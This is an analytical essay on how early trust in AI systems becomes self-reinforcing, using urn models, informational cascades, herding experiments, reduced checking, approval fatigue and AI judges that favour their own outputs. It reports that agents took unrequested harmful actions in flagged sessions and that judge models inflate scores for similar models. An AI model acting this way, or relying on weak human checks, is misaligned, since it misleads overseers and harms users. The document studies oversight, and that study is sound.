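It is difficult to find two pieces of work that differ only in their authors' fame. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (Merton, 1988) describes a pair that comes close. The geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby wrote two papers together, published them back to back and took turns as first author. The paper with Lewontin, who was better known, as first author received about 525 citations, and the other received about 310. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, but the more-cited paper reported results and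 the other described the method, so readers may have had more use for the results.

### Improvement and informed copying

A system that allocators choose repeatedly may deserve to be chosen. Its developer can learn from and correct failures in use, and a deploying company can improve its own instructions, as Vercel did during its three-week silent run. The system would then be more reliable in its second role than in its first. Merton describes something similar in schools, where children who show ability early get better teaching and more encouragement, so some of their lead becomes real. An allocator is right to pick the improved system, even if it got the chance to improve by luck.

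Copying another company's choice can also be sensible. If that company ran the strict test, which few unreliable systems pass, and would have accepted only a system that passed, its choice is almost as informative as the test. But if it chose A for its public leaderboard rank, its choice adds no information beyond the rank. Someone who sees only a list of customers can't tell which of these happened.

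Records of who was chosen cannot easily separate these explanations. Perc (2014), in *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, points out that the Matthew effect is only one of many possible causes of a very unequal distribution. For example, one developer's models could hold most of the high-trust roles because they were better from the start. The most convincing evidence therefore comes from experiments that assign early success at random. A simple model also shows how much inequality luck alone could produce.

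### Two equally reliable systems in an urn

The model is called a Pólya urn, after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn starts with one ball for system A and one for system B. Each time a role becomes available, an allocator draws a ball at random, gives the role to that system, and puts the ball back with another ball for the same system. The systems are equally reliable, so the draws reflect only past choices.

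The first choice is even. If A wins it, the urn holds two A balls and one B ball, and A's chance of the next role is 2/3. If A wins again, its chance rises to 3/4. Over three roles, A can win exactly two in three different orders:

A, A, B: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

A, B, A: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

B, A, A: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

The order makes no difference, and the total is 3/12, or 1/4. A also has a 1/4 chance of winning none of the three roles, one of them, or all of them. The same thing happens for any number of roles n. Each particular order in which A wins k of them has a probability of k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!, and there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such orders, so:

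P(A wins k of n roles) = 1 / (n + 1)

Every split of the roles is equally likely, so in the long run A's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. In 40% of histories, one system therefore ends with more than 80% of the roles. If the allocators had tossed a coin each time instead, the chance of such a lopsided result after 100 roles would be less than one in a billion.

If A instead starts with two balls and B with one, perhaps because A's developer is better known, the probability that A's long-run share is below x is x². A then has a 0.5² = 25% chance of ending behind and a 75% chance of ending ahead. The equal urn is in this position after its first choice, so whichever system wins the first role by luck has a 75% chance of ending ahead.

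Long records make the process much steadier. If each system started with ten balls, one of them would end with over 80% of the roles in only 0.3% of histories. Luck matters most when neither system has much of a record, as with newly released models.

Real allocators may respond to rankings more than to exact counts. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, analyse systems in which only the order of the competitors affects what happens next. They prove that, if a higher rank brings faster growth on average, the ranking eventually stops changing. Their framework allows some competitors to be more attractive than others. In an invented example, allocators who ignore the ranking choose system A over system B 60% of the time because A is better. Allocators who see the ranking choose A 80% of the time when A leads and B 70% of the time when B leads.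 If the two start level, and A has an 8/15 chance of winning the next role whenever they are tied, A ends permanently ahead in 60% of histories. In the other 40%, B ends permanently ahead and gets 70% of the roles in the long run, despite being the worse system.

The outcome is more extreme if a system's chance of being chosen rises faster than in proportion to the roles it already has. In the urn, a system with twice as many balls is twice as likely to get the next role. If it were four times as likely, one system would eventually receive practically every role. Perc reviews this result for growing networks, where this faster-than-proportional growth ends in a monopoly.

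### When ignoring one's own evidence is rational

Careful allocators can end up copying each other, as the blind ones in an urn model do. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Abhijit Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) showed how this happens. An informational cascade begins when people who choose one after another find it rational to follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests.

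Suppose one of two systems is better, and nobody knows which. Each company runs a private test that points to the better system 60% of the time, so each result has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Companies choose in turn and see what earlier companies chose, but not their test results. If a company's other evidence favors neither system, it follows its own test.

The first company chooses A because its test favoured A. The second company's test also favours A, so it chooses A too. The third company can work out that both tests favoured A, which makes the odds 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 that A is better. If its own test favours B, the odds fall only to 1.5 to 1, so it should still choose A. Because the third company would choose A whatever its test showed, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. Every later company also chooses A, so even a thousand choices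 of A provide only as much evidence as the first two tests.

A cascade starts as soon as one system is two choices ahead. In each pair of companies, both tests are right with a probability of 0.36 and both wrong with a probability of 0.16. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that everyone settles on the worse system is therefore:

0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 31%

A majority vote among 100 such tests would pick the better system about 97% of the time, so the companies have plenty of evidence between them but waste nearly all of it. A wrong cascade is most likely when the tests are uninformative. The chance is 1.2% with tests that are right 90% of the time, but 48% with tests that are right 51% of the time. A test that is right 51% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, about the same as a pass on the easy test that A and B took earlier.

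Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. In this example, one published result with a ratio a little over 1.5 in favour of B would make later companies use their own tests again. But the model assumes that companies reason correctly about each other. A company that treated the thousand choices as a thousand independent tests would be almost impossible to persuade.

### Lock-in

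Cascades arise because companies are unsure which system is better. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur described a process that doesn't depend on this uncertainty. Each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next user, for instance because other firms build compatible tools or more people learn how to use it.

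Suppose half of all companies would get 2 more units of value from system A than from system B, and the other half would get 2 more from B. Each company that already uses a system adds 0.5 units to that system's value for newcomers. While the systems have similar numbers of users, each company chooses the one that suits it better. Once A is five users ahead, those extra users add 2.5 units, so even companies that B suits better choose A, and A's lead can only grow. Because companies arrive in a random order, one system is certain to get five users ahead eventually, and chance determines which.

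Switching costs can similarly lock in a single organisation. A company that has used A for a year has written instructions, approval policies and permission rules for it, and would have to redo some of that work for B. In the earlier example where both systems passed the strict test and B was cheaper, B's expected gain was only about 0.04 higher than A's, so a switching cost of 0.05 would be enough to keep the company with A. Keeping A would be reasonable, but other allocators would be wrong to read it as a sign that A is the better system.

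### Songs, crowdfunding and petitions

Nobody can rerun a real market to see whether the same product wins again, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several markets side by side. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided into eight separate "worlds", and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads.

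Download counts made success more unequal. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than they were among people who chose independently. The counts also made success less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity, than in the first, which arranged them randomly. This suggests that a ranked list of AI systems could encourage more copying than an unranked list with the same numbers.

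Salganik and colleagues add that success would look predictable in retrospect to someone who saw only one world, because the people in it seemed to agree on which songs were good. Buyers of AI systems also see only one history, and may mistake their agreement for evidence.

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave early success to randomly chosen recipients on real websites, whereas the music market did not give any particular song a head start. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, explains that luck and bandwagons are hard to distinguish from quality that only gradually becomes visible. Random selection deals with this because the lucky group should be no better than the rest.

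The researchers used four sites: the crowdfunding platform Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia, and the petition site Change.org. On Kickstarter, they chose 200 new, unfunded projects and donated to 100 of them. According to the State University of New York, 70% of the projects they donated to later attracted other donations, compared with 35% of the rest. Some accounts give the second figure as 39%.

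The press release *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that doubling the initial funding did not double later success. This is consistent with the urn model, which also has diminishing returns. Starting with two balls against one instead of one against one raises a system's expected share from 50% to 67%, and a third ball raises it only to 75%. If high-trust roles work similarly, a system's first such role would help it far more than its tenth.

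The evidence from petitions is weaker. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues report that the original experiment, with 200 petitions, found no significant effect of extra signatures. They repeated it with 400 petitions that differed only in controlled ways, using a wider range of signature counts, and found that petitions with more initial signatures attracted more later ones. But the effect was small, and they conclude that popularity counts may play only a minor part in how such campaigns turn out. One possible reason is that people sign a petition because they already agree with it, whereas a donor to an unknown project may be looking for signs that it will succeed.

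### Attention among AI agents

AI agents increasingly choose tools, sources and other agents for themselves, so it matters whether they copy each other too. An early simulation suggested that they might. In *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played both the managers of two restaurants and the 50 customers who chose between them each day for 15 days. Popular restaurants became more popular, though the effect was weaker when customers decided in groups. The restaurants could also spend their income on better chefs, so part of the leader's advantage may have come from real improvement.

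*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) adapted the music market for agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent read the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and listed those it would read in full. Agents chose one after another in ten communities of 100. In five of the communities, agents also saw how many earlier agents in their community had selected each paper.

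| Average or total | No information about others | Earlier selections visible |
|---|---|---|
| Papers selected per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's selections | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Papers selected at least once in any of the five communities | 90 | 73 |

The Gini coefficient measures concentration, from 0 when every paper gets equal attention to nearly 1 when a single paper gets it all. Each of the five communities where agents could see earlier selections had a higher coefficient than any of the five where they couldn't. The agents who saw them also chose fewer papers, which alone could leave more papers unselected, but the gap remained when Chupilkin compared equal numbers of selections.

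Chupilkin tested whether early leads persisted by comparing each paper's selection rate among a community's first ten agents with its rate among the other ninety, after removing differences in the papers' overall popularity. When selections were visible, a paper that was 10 percentage points ahead early on was about 3.1 points ahead later. When they were hidden, the later lead was 0.2 points. In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour, a 10-point lead over the first ten choices leads to an expected later lead of 8.3 points. The comparison is loose, since agents could select as many papers as they liked, but it suggests that these agents relied on popularity much less than the urn's allocators do.

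In a second experiment, Chupilkin assigned early popularity at random, using 20 papers of middling appeal and 20 new communities of ten agents. In each community, half of these papers started with five selections that no agent had made. Agents chose papers 60% of the time with this head start and 14.5% of the time without it. The gap was slightly larger among the last five agents than the first five, so it showed no sign of fading over this short period.

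The study's design partly explains why the effect is so large. The first agent in each community saw five selections beside ten papers and zeros beside the other 104, which would make any early lead stand out. The agents also had no reason to be careful, because they faced no penalty for listing a paper and never had to read it. Informed copying can explain little of the result, because every agent was a copy of the same model and read the same abstracts. A real earlier choice could therefore add little to a later agent's own judgement, and the random selections reflected no judgement. But the instructions did not reveal this, so an agent could reasonably have followed the others if it believed they were well informed. The study covers only one model, and populations that mix several models might copy less or copy different things.

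### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 study that criticised private testing on Chatbot Arena, describes how a leaderboard could create such a loop. The Arena collects users' prompts and votes, and gives developers some of the data from conversations with their own models. It showed users models from leading companies more often than other models. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received about 30%. A developer could use this data to train models that do better on the Arena, which would attract more users and more data.

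The Arena's operators disputed much of this. They said that any developer could test models before release, and that the system did not become unfair when one developer chose to submit more models than another. They objected that the study had undercounted open models, and that its largest estimate of the benefit from Arena data came from a separate automated benchmark, not the Arena's human votes.

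The second objection matters for the supposed loop. The study gives good reason to think that access to data was unequal and that the data can help, but it did not follow a model from a high rank to more data and then to a higher rank on the Arena itself. Users also prefer talking to strong models, which is an ordinary reason to show them more often.

### How far quality limits the effect

Salganik and colleagues treated a song's popularity among listeners who couldn't see download counts as a measure of its quality. When listeners could see the counts, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Copying therefore did little to rescue a very poor song and had much more influence over which decent songs became hits. By analogy, copying other people's choices of AI system might seldom put an obviously bad system in a high-trust role,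 but often decide which of several plausible candidates gets one.

False popularity can also wear off. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Chupilkin's agents likewise kept most of their preferences. The paper rankings in communities with and without visible selections had a correlation of 0.953, so copying mainly drew more attention to papers the model already favoured.

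Merton argues that other processes work against the accumulation of advantage and eventually slow it down. He uses this to explain why Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller, with all their advantages, had only about a third of American Nobel laureates within five years after the prize, rather than nearly all of them.

In these experiments, people and agents could partly judge the quality of what they were choosing. Listeners could hear a song before downloading it, and Chupilkin's agents could read every abstract. A company choosing a system to approve code changes may have only a test that nearly every candidate passes, so quality would do less to correct an early lead gained by luck. But companies also have reasons to copy less than the participants did. They can spend weeks on the decision, a bad choice would matter far more than a bad free download, and they often cannot see which systems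 other companies leave unsupervised. A serious failure might also end a system's popularity much faster than dullness ends a song's, as long as somebody notices the failure.

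## How trust changes the evidence about the trusted system

How much people already trust a system affects how likely they are to notice its failures. An organisation can get stuck with its first choice of system, even if it ignores what others have chosen, because that choice affects what it later learns about the system and its rivals.

### Only the chosen system builds a record

Suppose a company knows from long experience that system A succeeds on 80% of tasks. System B is new. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that B would succeed on 95% of tasks and a 70% chance that it would succeed on only 60%. Its estimate for B is therefore:

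0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

If the company gives each task to the system with the higher estimate, it will choose A every time. A's results provide no information about B, so the estimate for B never moves from 70.5%. There is a 30% chance that B is much better than A, in which case the company will keep passing it over without ever finding out.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this kind of difficulty the selective labels problem, which arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants bail. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing judges, because lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain. Someone studying AI systems could similarly look for companies that chose B, but would find none if every company reasoned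 the same way.

The chosen system's record has the same problem. Vercel's agent approves only low-risk code changes without review, so its good record with them is weak evidence of how it would handle risky ones.

Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. If the company had wrongly put B at 85%, it would have used B, watched it fail and revised the figure. If the estimate is too low, the company doesn't use B and so doesn't discover the mistake.

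A company that values learning might try B anyway, but it may still settle on the worse option. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild analyzed a shopkeeper who can charge one of two prices and does not know how many customers will buy at each. He showed that even a shopkeeper who experiments exactly as much as is worthwhile has some chance of settling permanently on the less profitable price, because a run of bad luck can make the better price seem not worth testing again.

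The same could happen to B. Suppose the company tries B on ten tasks. If B succeeds on nine, the company's estimate rises to 87% and it switches to B. If B succeeds on eight, the estimate falls to 67% and the company goes back to A. A system that really succeeds on 95% of tasks has an 8.6% chance of succeeding on eight or fewer out of ten, and the company would then get no further results from which to learn that the low score was bad luck.

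### Fewer checks make a system look better

A company also decides how closely to check the systems it uses. Suppose system A fails on 2% of its tasks, and staff trust it enough to check only 10% of them. If staff find failures only through these checks, they will see failures on 0.2% of A's tasks. System B fails on 1% of its tasks, but staff do not trust it yet and check every task, so they see all of its failures. A therefore appears to fail one-fifth as often as B, when it actually fails twice as often.

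More generally:

visible failure rate = true failure rate × share of tasks checked × share of failures that a check catches

If staff choose tasks to check at random and catch every failure among them, they can recover A's true failure rate by dividing 0.2% by 10%. Checking the tasks that looked most worrying would turn up more failures than a random sample, so the same division would make A look worse than it is.

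The distortion can grow if the visible rate determines how much people check. Suppose the company halves its checking whenever it sees failures on fewer than 0.5% of all tasks. If it starts by checking 20% of A's work, it sees a rate of 0.4% and cuts its checks to 10%. The visible rate falls to 0.2%, then to 0.1% after another cut, while A continues to fail on 2% of tasks. If the company had started by checking more than 25%, it would have seen a rate above 0.5% and kept checking at that level. It would also keep checking all of B's work, because B starts with full checks and a visible rate of 1%.

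Less checking also makes a clean record less informative, just as a short trial does. If staff check only ten of 1,000 tasks and find nothing wrong, that result is only 1.1 times as likely with a 1% failure rate as with a 2% one.

### How checking changes with experience

Anthropic studied how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions.

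This rise looks like growing trust, but there are other explanations. The study, excerpted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action, so some of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred all along. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using Claude Code long before their 750th session.

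Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. If so, they may be supervising the agent as carefully as before. However, only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already taken an irreversible action.

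On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, involved some human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

### How well people check

People can also keep approving every action but stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either run it in a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" once can remove many later opportunities to notice a problem.

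In 2026, Anthropic tested how well people check commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study, and in each session it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If an agent proposed dangerous commands at a constant rate, testers would catch about 70% fewer of them late in a long session, and the agent would seem to be getting safer.

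Anthropic ran the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Even so, a miss rate of about 86% on clearly dangerous commands is high enough that human approval alone seems to be weak evidence of safety.

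Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of commands overall, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the proportion caught by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic also found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in real sessions flagged by its safety systems. They occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but neither figure would include harm in sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

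Older psychological research also suggests that people watch less carefully when they rarely find anything. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer of an AI system that seldom fails has a similar task.

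Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied people who monitored an automated system during a flight simulation while doing other tasks. The participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The experiment did not involve AI agents, but it suggests that a reliable system's rare failures could be the hardest for people to catch.

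### When a trusted system judges its rivals

A company might use a system it trusts to grade other systems, including possible replacements. If the judge favours systems like itself, the evidence about its rivals will be distorted from the start. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. They measured the similarity of two models as:

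(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, suppose two models each get 90% of a set of true-or-false questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the questions, because they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how much probability each model gives each possible answer.

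Nine judge models marked free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

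Choosing a judge from another developer may not be enough to avoid this, because Goel and colleagues also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. The models they tested are now old, so the trend may have changed.

A judge can also favour models that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained small models on each set of answers and used the three original models to judge the small ones. In four of six comparisons, judges clearly favoured the models trained on their own answers. The other two, both between GPT-4o and Llama, showed almost no effect.

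The favouritism grew with the share of training data that came from the judge. If many developers train new models on a popular system's output, many of those models could be among the candidates that system grades. An allocator may be unable to identify them because most developers do not disclose their training data.

### How much judges favour themselves

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. To account for this, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges treated the same answers. In head-to-head comparisons, the judge from the Yi family of models gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the support, while judges from three other families gave them 42.1%. Without the other judges' results, the Yi judge's near-even split would have looked fair.

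All four families in the study benefited in this way, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. With the average advantage of 6.7 points, one of two equally good systems would appear to win about 57% of the time. More verdicts from the same judge would only make this false lead look more certain. All the models were older. The bias from answer order was larger, and swapping the two answers changed the judges' choice in 55% of cases.

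Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found the same pattern in newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the average gap, so the judges were probably responding to the answers' style or reasoning rather than to knowing who wrote them.

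The gap was about half as large when the models judged simulated patient consultations. In both tests, Ansari and colleagues compared each judge with the other judges, not with doctors. The gaps therefore show that judges disagree in their own favour, but not which judge is right about a particular answer.

Other recent studies found much less self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it cannot solve the problem. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge chose it as often. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers.

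In reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The rest of the self-preference may still matter for stronger judges. On the same tasks, the smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed no self-preference, but it rose to 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Chae and colleagues also found no self-preference when judges scored unlabelled sets of story elements. After adjusting for quality and each judge's harshness, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, they found that judges rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher on a seven-point scale. The models had chosen the elements from a shared list, so no selection contained a model's own wording. Judges may mainly favour familiar writing, which would fit Awuni and colleagues'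 finding that same-family text was more predictable to a judge, and that accounting for that predictability reduced the family effect by 61%.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no self-preference, even when told they were grading their own work. Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount on ambiguous questions. These results are reassuring about whether judges knowingly favour their own work, but less reassuring about whether they favour familiar work when they aren't told whose it is.

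A judge with no preference for itself can still be bad at assessing its rivals. A judge that accepts any plausible wrong answer treats all candidates equally, but its approval is weak evidence that any of them is good enough. A judge that makes the same mistakes as one candidate also favors that candidate, because it overlooks those mistakes but catches the ones other candidates make.

### Developers who expect no credit for reliability

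Allocators' beliefs can also affect how reliable new systems are. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993) modelled a similar effect among workers and employers in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* Workers decide whether to invest in skills that employers can observe only imperfectly. If employers expect few workers in a group to be skilled, they may demand such strong evidence that most members have little reason to acquire the skills, which makes the employers' expectation come true.

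Applying this model to AI developers is an inference. Suppose a developer can pay to make its system reliable, and companies use a test with three possible results:

| Result | Reliable systems | Unreliable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20% | 0% |
| Ordinary pass | 80% | 30% |
| Fail | 0% | 70% |

Companies want to be 90% sure before granting a high-trust role. They always grant it after an excellent result and never after a failure. An ordinary pass has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 30, or about 2.7, so whether it is enough depends on how sure companies were beforehand.

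Suppose the role is worth 1 to a developer, and making a system reliable would cost 0.1 for 20% of developers, 0.5 for 70% and 2 for the remaining 10%. If companies expect 90% of these developers' systems to be reliable, an ordinary pass raises the probability to more than 96%, which is enough for a system to get the role. A reliable system then always gets the role, and an unreliable one gets it 30% of the time. Reliability is therefore worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to a developer, so the 90% who can achieve it for 0.1 or 0.5 do so, as companies expected.

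If companies instead expect only 20% of systems from another group to be reliable, an ordinary pass raises the probability to just 40%, so they require an excellent result. A reliable system gets the role 20% of the time and an unreliable one never does. Reliability is therefore worth only 0.2, so only the 20% of developers with the lowest costs make their systems reliable, and the companies' expectation is again correct. The two groups face the same costs and take the same test, and neither companies nor developers are making a mistake given what they expect of each other.

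An ordinary pass is enough only if companies already think a developer is more than about 77% likely to be reliable. In the earlier example, a company thought A was 90% likely to be reliable and B 70%. If companies held those beliefs about established and new developers in general, most established developers would find reliability worth paying for, but most new ones would not. The gap between the two groups would therefore grow from 20 percentage points to 70.

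A better test could break this pattern. If the test identified every system correctly, reliability would be worth 1 regardless of what companies believed, and 90% of developers in both groups would pay for it. The example also leaves out other reasons to make systems reliable, such as legal duties and customers with different beliefs. One company's low opinion would hardly matter, so the model is most relevant when many allocators are pessimistic for the same reason, such as their reliance on a shared leaderboard.

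There is some evidence that expectations affect people in this way. Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente (2017) studied cashiers in a French supermarket chain who were scheduled with different managers on different days. Ethnic minority cashiers worked more slowly and were absent more often when scheduled with managers more biased against minorities. A developer makes decisions over months rather than shifts, but it too could put less effort into qualities that customers seem unlikely to notice or reward.

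### Wide use can also expose faults

People check a smaller share of a trusted system's work, but they also give it more work, so its faults have more opportunities to appear. Suppose two systems each have a serious fault that shows up once in 100,000 tasks. If the less trusted system does 10,000 tasks and people check all of them, they have about a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the more trusted system does 10 million tasks and people check only 1% of them, they check 100,000 tasks and have a 63% chance.

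Wide use therefore helps to correct mistaken trust if the amount of work grows faster than the share checked falls. If the work doubles every time the share halves, people check as many tasks as before and find faults no faster. The evidence may also be scattered. If 1,000 companies split those 10 million tasks equally, each checks only 100, and the one company that sees the fault may dismiss it as a fluke unless it hears from others.

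Wide use can even make a system look worse than it is. Suppose system A causes an incident once in 10,000 tasks and does 10 million tasks, while system B causes one in 1,000 and does 10,000. A will cause about 1,000 incidents and B about ten. Someone who counted news reports would think A was far worse, although B is ten times as likely to cause an incident on each task.

Whether an early mistake lasts depends on what it is about and on who is in a position to notice:

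| Mistake | More likely to last if... | More likely to come to light if... |
|---|---|---|
| Underrating a rejected system | every allocator rejects it | some allocators use it and share their results |
| Overrating a trusted system | its failures are silent and people check less over time | its failures cause obvious damage, or people keep checking a random sample |
| Relying on a biased judge | all the judges are related to the trusted system or share its mistakes | people or dissimilar systems judge the same work |
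| Expecting too little of a group of developers | most reliable systems get only ambiguous test results | good systems can prove themselves whoever made them |

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report shows that a developer can have incomplete evidence about its own model. An automated monitor read at least 10% of most employees' Claude Code prompts, and employees often reported surprising behaviour. But Anthropic had made only a modest effort to check how reliable the employees' reports were and was not confident that they would reveal every important kind of problem. For outside customers, it had no monitoring aimed specifically at sabotage and relied on users and researchers to report problems.

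In 2026, developers reduced their trust in AI systems when they learned of serious failures. OpenAI placed new restrictions on its research agents, and Anthropic raised its risk rating. But Anthropic discovered the January break-in only seven months after it happened, and until then it continued to treat its models' record as clean.

Some products withdraw trust automatically. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This rule responds quickly to failures the classifier detects, but not to those it misses. It also returns the decision to people, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did in Anthropic's own experiment.

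Even an accurate selection process can take a long time to undo an early lead. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups competing for limited college places. In the model, colleges can tell exactly who is well qualified and give those people priority. Attending college makes a person's successors more likely to be well qualified. Chance alone repeatedly puts one group ahead, but if college helps both groups equally, each lead eventually fades. This takes longer when college makes more difference.

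But if members of the leading group also get even a slight extra boost, for example from better contacts, a lead that began by chance becomes permanent. High-trust roles might work like college places if developers learn from these roles how to make their next systems more reliable. Leading developers might also get an extra boost by attracting better engineers. Chance leads are larger in small groups, and only a few developers make the most capable AI systems.

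## Ways to keep early trust from deciding later trust

A company that always uses the system it already trusts never finds out whether it was right to pass over the others. The most direct remedy is to give one of those others some real work under supervision.

### Trying the system that would not be chosen

In the earlier example, system A succeeds on 80% of tasks. The untried system B has a 30% chance of succeeding on 95% of them and a 70% chance of succeeding on only 60%, which averages 70.5%. Giving B a trial of 50 tasks would therefore cost the company, on average:

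50 × (0.80 − 0.705) = 4.75 successes

If B proves better, the company switches and gains 15 percentage points on every later task. If B proves worse, the company goes back to A and loses nothing more. The average gain per later task is:

0.3 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.045

Dividing 4.75 by 0.045 gives about 106, so the trial leads to more successes overall if more than about 106 tasks remain after it. This calculation assumes that the trial identifies B correctly, which a 50-task trial would do more than 99.9% of the time. A ten-task trial would lose 0.95 successes and make up for them after about 27 more tasks, but it would give the wrong result more often. The 50-task trial is the better choice if the company has more than about 550 tasks to assign in total.

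The calculation changes if a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B has a hidden fault which, on one task in 1,000, does as much damage as losing 10,000 successes, and that A has no such fault. The expected loss from the 50-task trial rises by 25 successes, to about 30. The company would also learn almost nothing about the fault, because 50 uneventful tasks lower its probability only from 5% to 4.8%. If the company then switched to B, its expected loss from the fault would be about 0.48 successes per task, over three times the 0.15 it would gain from a better B. Switching would therefore not be worthwhile, however many tasks remained.

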